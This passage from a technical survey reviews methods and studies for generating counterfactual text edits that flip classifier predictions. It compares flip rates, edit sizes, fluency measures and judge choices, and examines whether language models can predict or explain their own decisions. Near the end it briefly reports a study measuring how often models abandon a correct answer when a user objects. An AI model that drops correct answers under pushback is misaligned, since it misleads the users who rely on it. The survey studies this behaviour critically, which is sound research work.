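CLOSS turns the adjusted numbers back into words by running them through a language model after each of 30 small steps. Each time, the model predicts a likely new word for every position, which gives 30 candidates per position.

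Second, CLOSS estimates how much each candidate helps in combination with others. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" might do little while the review still ends in 8/10, but a lot once the rating has changed too. CLOSS tries random combinations of a fixed size and gives each substitution a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what a player adds to a team:

value of s = average effect of combinations with s − average effect of combinations without s.

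If combinations with "dreadful" raise the probability of "negative" by an average of 0.5, and those without it by 0.2, its value is 0.3.

Third, a beam search adds the most valuable substitutions one at a time and stops at the first flip or after replacing 15% of the words.

On short film reviews, with a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, CLOSS failed in 4.2% of cases and changed 3.1% of the words. The reviews averaged 57 words, so a typical edit changed about two. Without Shapley values, the failure rate rose to 9.4% and the share of words changed to 5.7%. Leaving out the first step raised failures to 7.3% but improved perplexity from 72 to 63. According to Pope and Fern, adjusting the embeddings makes a flip more likely but can make them unlike anything in the real text the language model was trained on.

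CLOSS can only substitute words. It sometimes distorts an opinion word into a non-word, perhaps because it can't delete the word. The same kind of distortion, "awfull", fooled the crude classifier in the opening section. CLOSS also often changes one or two opinion words while the rest of the review still supports the old label.

These are the three methods' results from their original papers. The papers measure size and fluency differently, so the rows are not a ranking.

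| Method | Texts | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% of words | 0.981 (ideal 1) |
| MiCE | Newsgroup posts, by topic | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| MiCE | Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |
| CLOSS | Short film reviews | 95.8% | 3.1% | perplexity 72 |
| CLOSS | Questions paired with passages | 94.9% | 3.3% | perplexity 92 |
| Polyjuice | Single sentences and sentence pairs | no target | distance 0.25 | people judged 76–86% fluent |

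### Hawks and doves at the central bank

Film reviews are an easy test because their language is ordinary and opinion words are plentiful. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) tried a harder test in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, using 494 sentences from the US Federal Reserve's speeches, minutes and press conferences. A classifier labels each sentence as hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral.

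The researchers compared Polyjuice with two other generators, RELITC and PPLM. RELITC masks the words that matter most to the classifier, as MiCE does, and fills the gaps one word at a time to suit the target label. PPLM steers GPT-2 towards the target label by adjusting the model's internal numbers as it writes. Each generator produced five edits per sentence. If any of the five reached the target label, the researchers kept the one that scored highest for it.

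Native English speakers rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Central bank employees rated edits to five of those sentences for fluency and plausibility.

| Measure | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target label | 34% | 51% | 74% |
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 91 | 37 | 101 |
| Fluency, native speakers | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
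| Fluency, experts | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

Perplexity ranks the generators in almost the reverse order of readers' fluency ratings. PPLM has by far the best perplexity score, partly because it favours text to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability, but both groups of readers rated it the least fluent. PPLM often stopped mid-sentence when it reached its length limit. Across individual edits, perplexity had almost no correlation with native speakers' ratings (−0.06). Smaller edits got somewhat better ratings (a correlation of −0.21 with edit distance).

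RELITC shows the filler's fault in text about monetary policy. The filler had learned the field's vocabulary and which terms go with which label, but the experts found terms that were factually wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence. Polyjuice, which had learned less of this vocabulary, scored slightly higher on plausibility, but the comparison used only five sentences, so that ranking could easily change. The low scores matter more, since even the best of the three was below the middle of the scale.

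### MiCE in Spanish

The original MiCE works only in English and depends on a software library that its developers have since abandoned. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* (2026), Benoit Cea rebuilt it as MMiCE, with a smaller editor and a multilingual version of T5. He tested it on film reviews, Chilean tweets that a classifier labels as hate speech or not, and Spanish radiology reports.

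One radiology report can mention several findings, so the reports needed a new way of choosing words to mask. MMiCE tries to reverse the prediction for only one finding, such as nodules. MiCE's gradient totals show how strongly a word affects the prediction but not in which direction. MMiCE keeps the sign, so it can separate words that support a finding from words that count against it. This raised the average flip rate on the reports from 96.0% to 99.2%.

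The table gives the range across all of MMiCE's settings. A multilingual language model computed the perplexities.

| Texts | Flip rate | Perplexity of originals | Perplexity of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 256 | 311–338 |
| Chilean tweets | 99.2–99.8% | 1,072 | 1,443–2,575 |
| Radiology reports | 85.6–99.7% | 166 | 310–364 |

The edits were less predictable than the originals on all three datasets, with about twice the perplexity on the radiology reports. In one report, MMiCE changed "vasos coronarios" (coronary vessels) to "vasos costarios", which means nothing in Spanish. But the perplexities are unstable. With the same settings, the average for film reviews was 71 on a sample of 100 and 319 on a sample of 1,000, perhaps because a few very odd texts dominate it.

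Benoit Cea also tried choosing edits with MAUVE instead of edit distance. MAUVE measures how closely a set of edited texts resembles a set of real ones. He expected a measure suited to each domain to produce more fluent edits. MAUVE gave the best result on the tweets but the worst average on the radiology reports.

The edit distances reported for film reviews, 0.133 to 0.146 for MMiCE and 0.173 for MiCE, are not directly comparable. MMiCE counts characters where MiCE counts words, and it explains a different classifier. Changing 8/10 to 3/10 in our 20-word review gives a distance of 0.05 by words but 0.01 by characters. The reported speedup, from 1,254 seconds per edit with MiCE to 44 with MMiCE, is also hard to interpret, because Ross and colleagues reported about 15 seconds for MiCE.

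Benoit Cea's comparison with Polyjuice is doubtful too. He reports that Polyjuice flipped 0.03% of the film reviews, which would be less than one review in a sample of 1,000. The figure may be a proportion, which would make it 3%. Either way, it is far below the 34% on central bank sentences, which were much shorter and which Polyjuice had five attempts at flipping.

### MiCE and CREST on the same benchmark

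*CREST* (2023) replaces MiCE's gradients with a rationalizer, a model that learns to pick out the few words that justify a prediction. CREST masks those words, and T5 fills the gaps. The explanation can therefore only point to particular words, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

*Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) tests both methods on the same classifiers. In the second dataset, the classifier decides whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3.5 rated the coherence of each edited text from 1 to 5.

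| Method and texts | Flip rate | Words or word parts changed | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE, film reviews | 100% | 38.5 | 62 | 2.81 |
| CREST, film reviews | 71% | 70.5 | 45 | 1.27 |
| MiCE, sentence pairs | 85% | 5.6 | 100 | 3.31 |
| CREST, sentence pairs | 39% | 3.5 | 61 | 2.74 |

CREST has better perplexity on both datasets but worse coherence, which again suggests that perplexity is a poor guide to whether a text makes sense. MiCE is still hard to beat at flipping predictions, but on film reviews, prompted language models now match it with smaller edits when the classifier checks their drafts.

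## Prompting a language model to edit text

MiCE and CLOSS use a classifier to work out an edit, whereas a person can read a text and rewrite it. Researchers turned to prompting to replace human edits, which were the standard. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers revise film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change the true label.

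In each pair, the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised only one sentence in each pair. The table shows how accurately a classifier labelled the pairs after training on different data.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
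| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 1,670 originals and their edits (8,300 pairs) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

On revised premises, a model trained on the small set with edits scored ten points higher than one trained on a set sixty times as large. The edits help because the label can often be guessed from the hypothesis alone. A network that saw only the hypotheses labelled 69% of ordinary test pairs correctly. When a worker changes the premise, the same hypothesis appears in the training data under two labels, so guessing from it stops working. When the network was retrained on the originals and edits together, it got only 44% right. Some of the ten points may also come from learning the workers' habits, since the same kind of edit appears in training and testing.

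Those habits can make the edits worse training data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) considers cases where a label depends on several features but workers, relying on simple patterns, change only a few of them. Suppose workers turn bad reviews into good ones by replacing "awful" but leave in complaints about the plot. The complaints then appear under both labels, and a classifier trained on the pairs may learn to ignore them.

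### From an instruction to a finished edit

Since editing by hand is slow and costly, researchers now often prompt a language model instead. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Name the feature and its new value, for example "change the sentiment from negative to positive".
2. Forbid other changes, if possible by naming them: "keep the spelling mistakes, the length and the emphasis".
3. Generate a draft, often after showing the model one or more worked examples.
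4. Check the draft with fixed rules, a classifier or another language model.
5. Retry if the draft fails, or discard the text.

Retries need a limit. Suppose the check wrongly passes one bad draft in five, and some text is so hard to edit that every draft is bad. A bad edit would pass 20% of the time with one attempt, but 67% of the time with up to five (1 − 0.8⁵). With unlimited retries, a bad edit would eventually pass for every such text.

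Early prompting often skipped the last two steps. In the CEval benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 a simple prompt and compared it with MiCE and similar methods, partly on 488 film reviews for which Kaushik and colleagues had collected human edits. The prompted model wrote better text but did worse on the counterfactual measures, which is unsurprising because a simple prompt gives the model no feedback from the classifier. In one of the benchmark's examples, a review flips to positive when "but it feels long" becomes "yet feels a bit long", whereas a writer asked for a positive review would change more than that. Nguyen and colleagues suggested combining prompting with methods like MiCE.

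### The same prompt in six languages

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, tested prompting on text in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B) edited sentence pairs from the XNLI dataset and sentences on seven topics from the SIB200 dataset. The prompt, always in English, contained one worked example and instructions to find the words behind the current label, choose replacements that suit the target label and substitute them.

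The models edited each text directly in its own language and also translated their English edits into the other five languages. A multilingual BERT classifier then labelled the results. The table gives the flip rates, averaged over the three models.

| Language | Pairs, direct | Pairs, translated | Topics, direct | Topics, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.6% | – | 89.1% | – |
| Spanish | 44.7% | 46.2% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
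| German | 42.4% | 44.9% | 78.4% | 90.0% |
| Arabic | 39.5% | 43.7% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Hindi | 39.2% | 42.8% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
| Swahili | 35.5% | 43.8% | 87.7% | 87.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that direct edits generally work better in the European languages. That holds for the sentence pairs, but German and Spanish came last on topics. Flips are also easier to get on topics, because a change to any of the six other topics counts, even if it isn't the one the edit was meant to produce.

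The result for Arabic topics is hard to interpret. The classifier identified the right topic for only 38% of the unedited texts, and the sample that the paper presents as Arabic is in another language written in Arabic script, apparently Acehnese, which is spoken in Sumatra. If the other texts aren't in Arabic either, these results aren't evidence about Arabic.

Translation raised most flip rates, but it also changed more of the text. Directly edited Swahili topic sentences had a similarity to the originals of 0.72 to 0.88, where 1 means the same meaning according to a language model, compared with about 0.26 for translated edits. The translator rewords even the parts that the English edit left alone, which may itself flip some predictions. Translating the unedited English sentences and counting the flips would show how many.

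The low flip rates on sentence pairs may be partly due to the prompt. In its worked example, "Brown-haired woman talking to man with backpack" is labeled as following from "A woman is talking to a man", although the premise mentions neither brown hair nor a backpack. The printed prompt also contains a fixed request for "the neutral relation", even when a later line gives a different target.

The prompt for changing a sentence's topic forbids unnecessary changes, but the topic involves nearly all of the sentence's content, so there is little left to preserve. The prompt's example turns "The athlete set a new record in the marathon" into "The patient showed improvement in the rehabilitation", which keeps three of the nine words.

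### Four kinds of error

Wang and colleagues found four recurring errors in the direct edits. The simplest was returning the original unchanged, which happened in 6.7% of topic edits and 2.1% of sentence-pair edits. Because an unchanged text can't flip a prediction, every copy counts as a failure. Copies make up over two fifths of the failures on topics, where about 15% of edits failed, but under 4% of the failures on sentence pairs, so retrying them would help much more with topics.

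Another error was answering in the wrong language. The models consistently answered in English, German or Spanish when asked to, but when asked for Arabic or Swahili they frequently misinterpreted the request or answered in English instead.

The remaining errors were in meaning. Models often just added a "not", which left the label unchanged or ambiguous. They also wrote contradictions, such as saying that an event both took place and was prohibited.

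When Wang and colleagues used edits as extra training data for a classifier, they filtered out only copies and edits in the wrong language, because software can find these easily. Finding bad negations and contradictions takes a careful reader. Filtering raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.2 points in English, 0.4 in Arabic, 0.7 in German and 1.2 in Spanish. Wang and colleagues also report gains of over two points in Hindi and Swahili, but the starting figures for those languages match those for the topic task instead of the sentence-pair task, so the comparison may mix the two.

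Even with a high flip rate, the edits were unreliable as training data. In topic classification, adding direct edits in all six languages to the training data changed accuracy by between −8.1 and +4.0 points, depending on the model and language. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to edits that changed the classifier's prediction without changing the true topic.

### Who decides whether the label changed

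When an edit is meant to change the true label, researchers often let the language model that wrote it judge whether the edit succeeded. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of judge matters. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news items, film reviews and sentence pairs, using two prompting methods. Ninety people then labelled a sample of 45 edits from each combination.

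The researchers compared people's answers with those of several kinds of judge. These included the generator itself, another model from its family, and a "distilled" model with the generator's architecture but extra training on a stronger model's answers. The independent judges were Phi-4 and Mistral Large, which had no special training for the task, and BERT and RoBERTa, which were fine-tuned on each dataset. The table averages the flip rates over all generators and both prompting methods, mostly for the edits that people also labelled.

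| Judge | News topics | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 48% | 85% | 70% |
| Same family | 51% | 85% | 70% |
| Distilled | 50% | 87% | 65% |
| Independent, not fine-tuned | 50% | 83% | 68% |
| Independent, fine-tuned | 30% | 80% | 66% |
| People | 75% | 58% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues counted how often each kind of judge came closest to human judgments and how often it came farthest from them. Independent judges without fine-tuning did best, coming closest 2.17 times as often as farthest. The ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned ones.

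The averages support the warning against fine-tuned judges, at least for news, but they give little reason to prefer an independent judge to the generator. The averages for those two differ by less than three points on every task, while both are at least 22 points from the human averages. Compared with people, the models found too few flips in news items and too many in film reviews, so no fixed correction would help.

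Accuracy on ordinary text is also an unreliable guide to how well a model judges edited text. BERT had an F1 score of 95 on real news items and Phi-4 only 80, yet Phi-4's flip rate for edited news was much closer to that of human judges. Edited news can be very unlike real news. For example, to turn a baseball report into business news, Llama 3 wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 "deals" in the stock market. The right label is unclear because the text makes no sense, but a judge that must choose from a list of labels cannot report that.

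The human answers are also an imperfect standard. People found a changed label in 100% of the sentence pairs, for all five generators and both methods, although their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55). Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the raters. The paper also says that each edit received two or more ratings, but 90 people rating 15 edits each could provide only one rating per edit.

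### How FitCF picks its examples

Worked examples can improve an edit, but someone has to supply them. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FITCF*, automate this with a BERT classifier. FitCF's selection works as follows:

1. Represent every text in the dataset as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and group similar texts into clusters (five for news, four for film reviews).
2. Take the texts nearest the centre of each cluster, so that the examples are typical but varied.
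3. Prompt the language model to edit them, listing the words that most influenced BERT's prediction.
4. Keep an edit only if BERT's label changes. Replace rejected ones with the next texts out from the centres.
5. When a new text arrives, put ten of these pairs in the prompt for news, or eight for film reviews, along with the new text's own important words.

An earlier method, FIZLE, prompts the language model to list the words that matter. When Llama 3 8B did this for news items, its list included words that weren't in the text 64.5% of the time. Taking the words from BERT instead avoids that problem.

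The number of examples mattered most. Wang and colleagues tried four ways of measuring which words influenced BERT. With Qwen2.5-72B on news, flip rates ranged from 39% to 77% with ten examples and from 14% to 18% with five. With ten examples but no BERT check, they ranged from 34% to 43%, though for three of the four methods the rate fell by less than five percentage points.

The examples in the prompt can be poor. One example in the paper changes only the tournament's name in a report of a tennis final, to "International Event", and the report is still plainly about sport. Another changes a headline about Wall Street's nest egg to one about the Olympics, but the article still discusses housing. If BERT accepted such edits, it made the same kind of mistake as the classifier whose prediction MiCE changed by altering a film's rating, and the prompt then gives the language model failed edits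 to imitate.

FitCF's final flip rates come from the model that wrote the edits, which also judges, yes or no, whether each edit changed the category. Llama 3 8B was the least accurate classifier of the three models tested, labelling 72% of real news items correctly, but it judged that 94% to 96% of its edits to those items had changed the category. The larger Qwen models were more accurate and reported far fewer flips. The ranking may therefore reflect how readily a model counts an edit as a flip as much as how well it edits.

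### Checks on an edited biography

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful pipeline for stopping a classifier from relying on a shortcut, such as a person's gender when it predicts their occupation. They edit each text so that there is a version for every value of the shortcut, run the classifier on all of them and average the predictions. If the classifier gives a 90% chance of "paralegal" to the female version of a biography and 30% to the male version, the equal-weighted average is 60%, whichever version was the original.

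One of their two tasks doesn't need a language model to make the edits. The classifier grades a solution to a maths problem, and the shortcut is a final sentence in which the user says that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect, or that they are unsure. A program replaces or removes that sentence without changing any other character, so the edit has no off-target changes.

Biographies have no such template, because gender can appear anywhere. The pipeline for them has several stages:

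1. Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, changes every sign of the person's gender, including pronouns, titles, first names and names inside email addresses. It must leave everything else alone, even awkward phrasing.
2. Opus may declare an edit infeasible. A biography of the first woman to lead a law society, for instance, has no straightforward male version.
3. Claude Sonnet, another Anthropic model, judges the edit from the input, the rewrite and the requested change.
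4. If the edit fails, Opus corrects it once and Sonnet judges it again.
5. A program runs five checks: the text has changed; no word such as "attorney" or "paralegal" remains; the gender markers it detects match the request; the length is 0.75 to 1.30 times the original; and no banned substitute for a job title has appeared.

Matton and colleagues discard any edit that still fails. The checks on job titles are there because a biography that states the occupation would make the task trivial. Letting the model give up also helps, because a model that must always answer will produce an edit even when no good one exists. Allowing only one correction limits the problem with repeated retries.

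The two tasks also show how much an imperfect editor affects the scores. Matton and colleagues tested each method on three versions of the test set, which contained the same solutions or biographies but different shortcut values. A perfect editor would produce the same edits from each version, so the method would get the same score. The scores were identical for the maths task, where the edits were exact. For the biographies, one method's AUC was 93.0, 92.4 and 92.1. These small differences come from the rewriting, since the underlying biographies didn't change.

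### Errors that pass every check

The length check is loose. A 60-word biography could lose a 15-word sentence about a law degree and still pass. The tidied restaurant review from the opening section would also pass, because it has seven words to the original's nine, a ratio of 0.78. The judge has to catch such changes, but may well treat a corrected spelling as harmless.

Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove an error that the editor makes every time, and stricter checks on individual pairs may not reveal it. One could instead train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals, as Kaushik and colleagues did with their human edits. If the classifier succeeds by using cues unrelated to the target feature, the editor is consistently changing something else as well.

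One of Matton and colleagues' methods weights each version of a biography by the probability the language model assigns to its wording, so clumsy phrasing affects the result. In the example above, suppose both versions should have equal weight, but awkward wording makes the male version nine times less probable. The weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the average rises from 60% to 84%. To catch such problems, the pipeline checks the weights across many texts and goes back to equal weights if the typical weight on one version exceeds 0.8. This test catches large, systematic differences in wording, but Matton and colleagues point out that weights can be wrong without being so lopsided.

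A judge can also miss the same errors as the editor. Opus and Sonnet come from the same company, and if both overlook that a college named in a biography admits only women, the edit will pass. People could estimate how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of accepted edits, since the rejected edits contain only the errors that the checks caught.

Discarding texts can also bias the estimate. The test set's 291 paralegal biographies include only those that had no explicit job title and that the editor could turn into male, female and neutral versions. Biographies in which gender is central are more likely to drop out, and a classifier may treat them differently. Suppose changing the gender shifts the prediction by 0.1 in 80 ordinary biographies and by 0.4 in 20 that the editor can't handle. The average over all 100 is 0.16, but the remaining 80 average 0.1, even if every edit is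 perfect. Reporting how many texts each check removed, and what they had in common, would at least show readers where the estimate may not apply.

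## Asking a model for the smallest change to its own answer

If a language model rates a patient as high risk for heart disease, a doctor might ask it what would have to be different for the rating to be low. If the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough, it has made a counterfactual edit to explain its own answer. The doctor can test that edit by giving the model the changed description. Checking whether a smaller change would also have worked is harder, because the doctor would have to try every smaller change, and ordinary text allows far too many.

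### Tables small enough to query in full

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using three tables that contain every possible combination of a few features.

| Table | Features (number of values) | Possible inputs | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | age (80), education (24) | 1,920 | Does this person earn over $50,000? |
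| House prices | area (20), bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4) | 1,600 | Does this house cost over $1.5 million? |
| Heart disease | age (11), sex (2), blood pressure (8), cholesterol (11) | 1,936 | Does this patient have heart disease? |

A template turns each row into sentences, and the model answers the question for every row. Its answers form a lookup table that shows exactly where its decision changes. The researchers then ask the model to revise each row so that it would have given the opposite answer. They look up the revised row in the table, and the edit is valid if the model gave the opposite answer there. The model's answers about house prices don't need to be accurate, because the test compares its edits only with its own answers.

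In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for any revision that would change its answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to measure its size. The model had to name the change without trying it out, whereas a search algorithm for loan data can run the model at every step.

### Measuring the overshoot

The measure is Gower's distance. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results over the *p* features:

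d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ).

It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows at opposite extremes of every feature. The excess distance is how much further an edit went than it had to:

excess distance = d(x, edit) − d(x, smallest valid edit).

Suppose a model puts a house with 3,000 square feet, 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors below $1.5 million. According to the lookup table, the nearest house that it puts above that price has 4,500 square feet and is otherwise the same. Areas run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the smallest valid edit has a distance of (1,500 / 9,500) / 4 = 0.04. These are the scores for four possible edits:

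| Edited house | Distance | Valid | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 sq ft, rest unchanged | 0.01 | no | not counted |
| 4,500 sq ft, rest unchanged | 0.04 | yes | 0 |
| 5,000 sq ft, rest unchanged | 0.05 | yes | 0.01 |
| 10,000 sq ft, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors | 0.64 | yes | 0.60 |

### Too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table gives averages over all seven.

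| Table and request | Valid edits | Excess distance of valid edits | Exactly the smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income, smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices, any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices, smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease, any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease, smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

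When asked for any change that would flip its answer, o3 succeeded every time, but its edits overshot the smallest change needed by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it returned the largest house in the table in 46% of cases, like the last edit in the example above. That edit is valid, but it shows the user only that the model classifies very large houses as expensive.

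When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly made edits too small to change their answers. Even o3's edits changed its answer only 50%, 40% and 32% of the time on the three tables. Across all models and tables, the share of edits that matched the smallest one rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any table.

The low excess distances for these requests overstate how well the models do. A small edit flips the answer only if the original was already close to the boundary, so it can't overshoot by much. Adding 500 square feet fails for the 3,000-square-foot house, but it would be the smallest successful edit for a 4,000-square-foot one. A rule that always changed the area by one step would therefore get some exact matches without using any information about the model. Mayne and colleagues don't report how often such a rule would succeed, so even 14.9% may overstate how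 well the models can predict their own decisions.

The conflict between validity and minimality doesn't depend on Gower's distance. With Llama 3.3 70B, Mayne and colleagues also tried Wachter's MAD-weighted distance, a squared distance and the similarity between sentence embeddings. Every edit was valid when any change would do, and only 12% to 15% were when the model had to make the smallest change. (They describe this as a test on house prices, but the figures for Gower's distance match their income results, so the comparison may mix two tables.)

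None of 20 rewordings of each request led to edits that were both valid and minimal. In the main tests, every model except o3 always chose the most probable next word. When the models sampled words at random instead, average validity for the smallest income edits changed little, from 36% to 34%.

### Why the models miss

A model can't find its decision boundary if the boundary moves whenever the question is reworded. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

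Poor arithmetic is a better explanation for some of the models. When Mayne and colleagues asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time and the other four were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But o3, which made no mistakes on this test, still found the smallest edit for only 24% of houses.

The remaining possible explanation is that the model predicts its own answers poorly. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning about houses, the researchers found general reasoning about what makes houses expensive, but no explicit attempt to work out how the model itself would answer. They then gave it a six-step plan to propose an edit, predict its own answer, adjust the edit and repeat this for at least five candidates. The share of valid edits rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid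 edits exceeded the smallest change needed by slightly more than before.

One printed example starts from a house of 10,000 square feet. The model correctly calculates that removing 500 square feet is the smallest possible change, then predicts, with little basis, that this would probably bring the price below $1.5 million. The failures most likely occur because models are poor at predicting their own answers, although this evidence comes from one model, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in another conversation.

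### Why the edit needs a new conversation

The answers in the lookup table come from conversations with no request for an edit. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) show how much this matters in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* They tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, including film reviews, financial tweets and school maths problems.

For the maths problems, the researchers added a random number from 1 to 10 to the model's answer and asked the model to revise the problem so that the correct answer would be the new number. In one case, Llama correctly worked out that a parcel of sweets weighed 16 pounds, and was then asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

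The table shows how often three of the models gave the target answer to their own revised problems.

| Model | New conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |

Testing the edit in the same conversation leaves the target number in the model's context, so the model can repeat it without solving the revised problem. The edit is supposed to show what the model would answer if given only the revised problem, so the same model should be tested in a fresh context. An edit meant to change the true label needs an outside judge instead.

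The earlier conversation can also lower the score. On decisions such as whether to grant someone a loan, Llama 3.3 70B gave the target answer 90% of the time in a new conversation and 77% of the time in the same conversation.

For short film reviews, the larger Llama, Gemma and Mistral models made valid edits 94% to 99% of the time, but those edits changed 42% to 72% of the text. For maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B made few valid edits, which changed about 5% of the text. This resembles the conflict that Mayne and colleagues found, but the maths task is also harder because a revised problem must lead to one exact number, while a review has only two possible labels.

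### Larger models and different prompts

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results for the plain prompt, the larger model in a family made valid edits more often in 12 of 18 comparisons. This seems to contradict their statement that smaller models tend to make valid edits more often.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) find a much clearer effect of model size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all their tests, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

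They also compared three ways of prompting. In the plain prompt, they gave the model the text and its current label and asked for a minimal edit. In the second, they made the same request in the conversation where the model had classified the text. In the third, they first asked the model to list the words behind its prediction and then let it change only those. The table averages the results over all models and both tasks. Closeness is 1 for an unchanged text, and the last column shows how much of the editing fell within passages people had marked as evidence for the label.

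| Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | Edits to marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Same conversation | 65% | 0.76 | 43% |
| List the words first | 63% | 0.80 | 46% |

Listing the words first seems to have led to smaller and better-placed edits, with little or no loss of validity. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude instead that it makes edits look more convincing but less faithful to the model's behaviour. Their results only partly support this, because the flip rate was lower than with the conversation prompt but no lower than with the plain one.

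These results are consistent with the low scores on the small tables, because closeness measures how much of the original text is kept, and nobody knows how close the smallest valid edit would have been. In an example from the paper, a model changes the description of a film from "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", when fewer changes might have been enough.

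### What newer models can do

The newest model in these three studies is o3, from April 2025. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on a similar task, including the more recent GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a medical exam question that would make a particular wrong answer right. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) led to the target answer through a plausible and limited change. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, did best with 63%, though it answered 87% of the original questions correctly. Language models judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them.

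In one successful edit, MedGemma changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a drug. A model that usually calculates doses correctly can find that edit by arithmetic, without knowing anything about itself. But to find the price at which it starts to call a house expensive, a model needs to know about its own judgments, because no textbook gives that price.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-prediction without asking for edits. They asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28). Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were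 not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller models.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The study had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, explain their answers about patients, employees and others. Other models then predicted their answers on similar cases, and made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the explanations. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to information about how they reach their answers. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and an explanation can improve predictions without identifying the exact point where the answer changes.

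Training can improve both skills. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) identified the word that most affected each prediction, replaced it with one that suited another label, and trained models on the results. After training, the share of one-word edits by Tulu-2 13B, an older model, that flipped its prediction rose from 30% to 60% on tweets but fell from 24% to 19% on sentence pairs.

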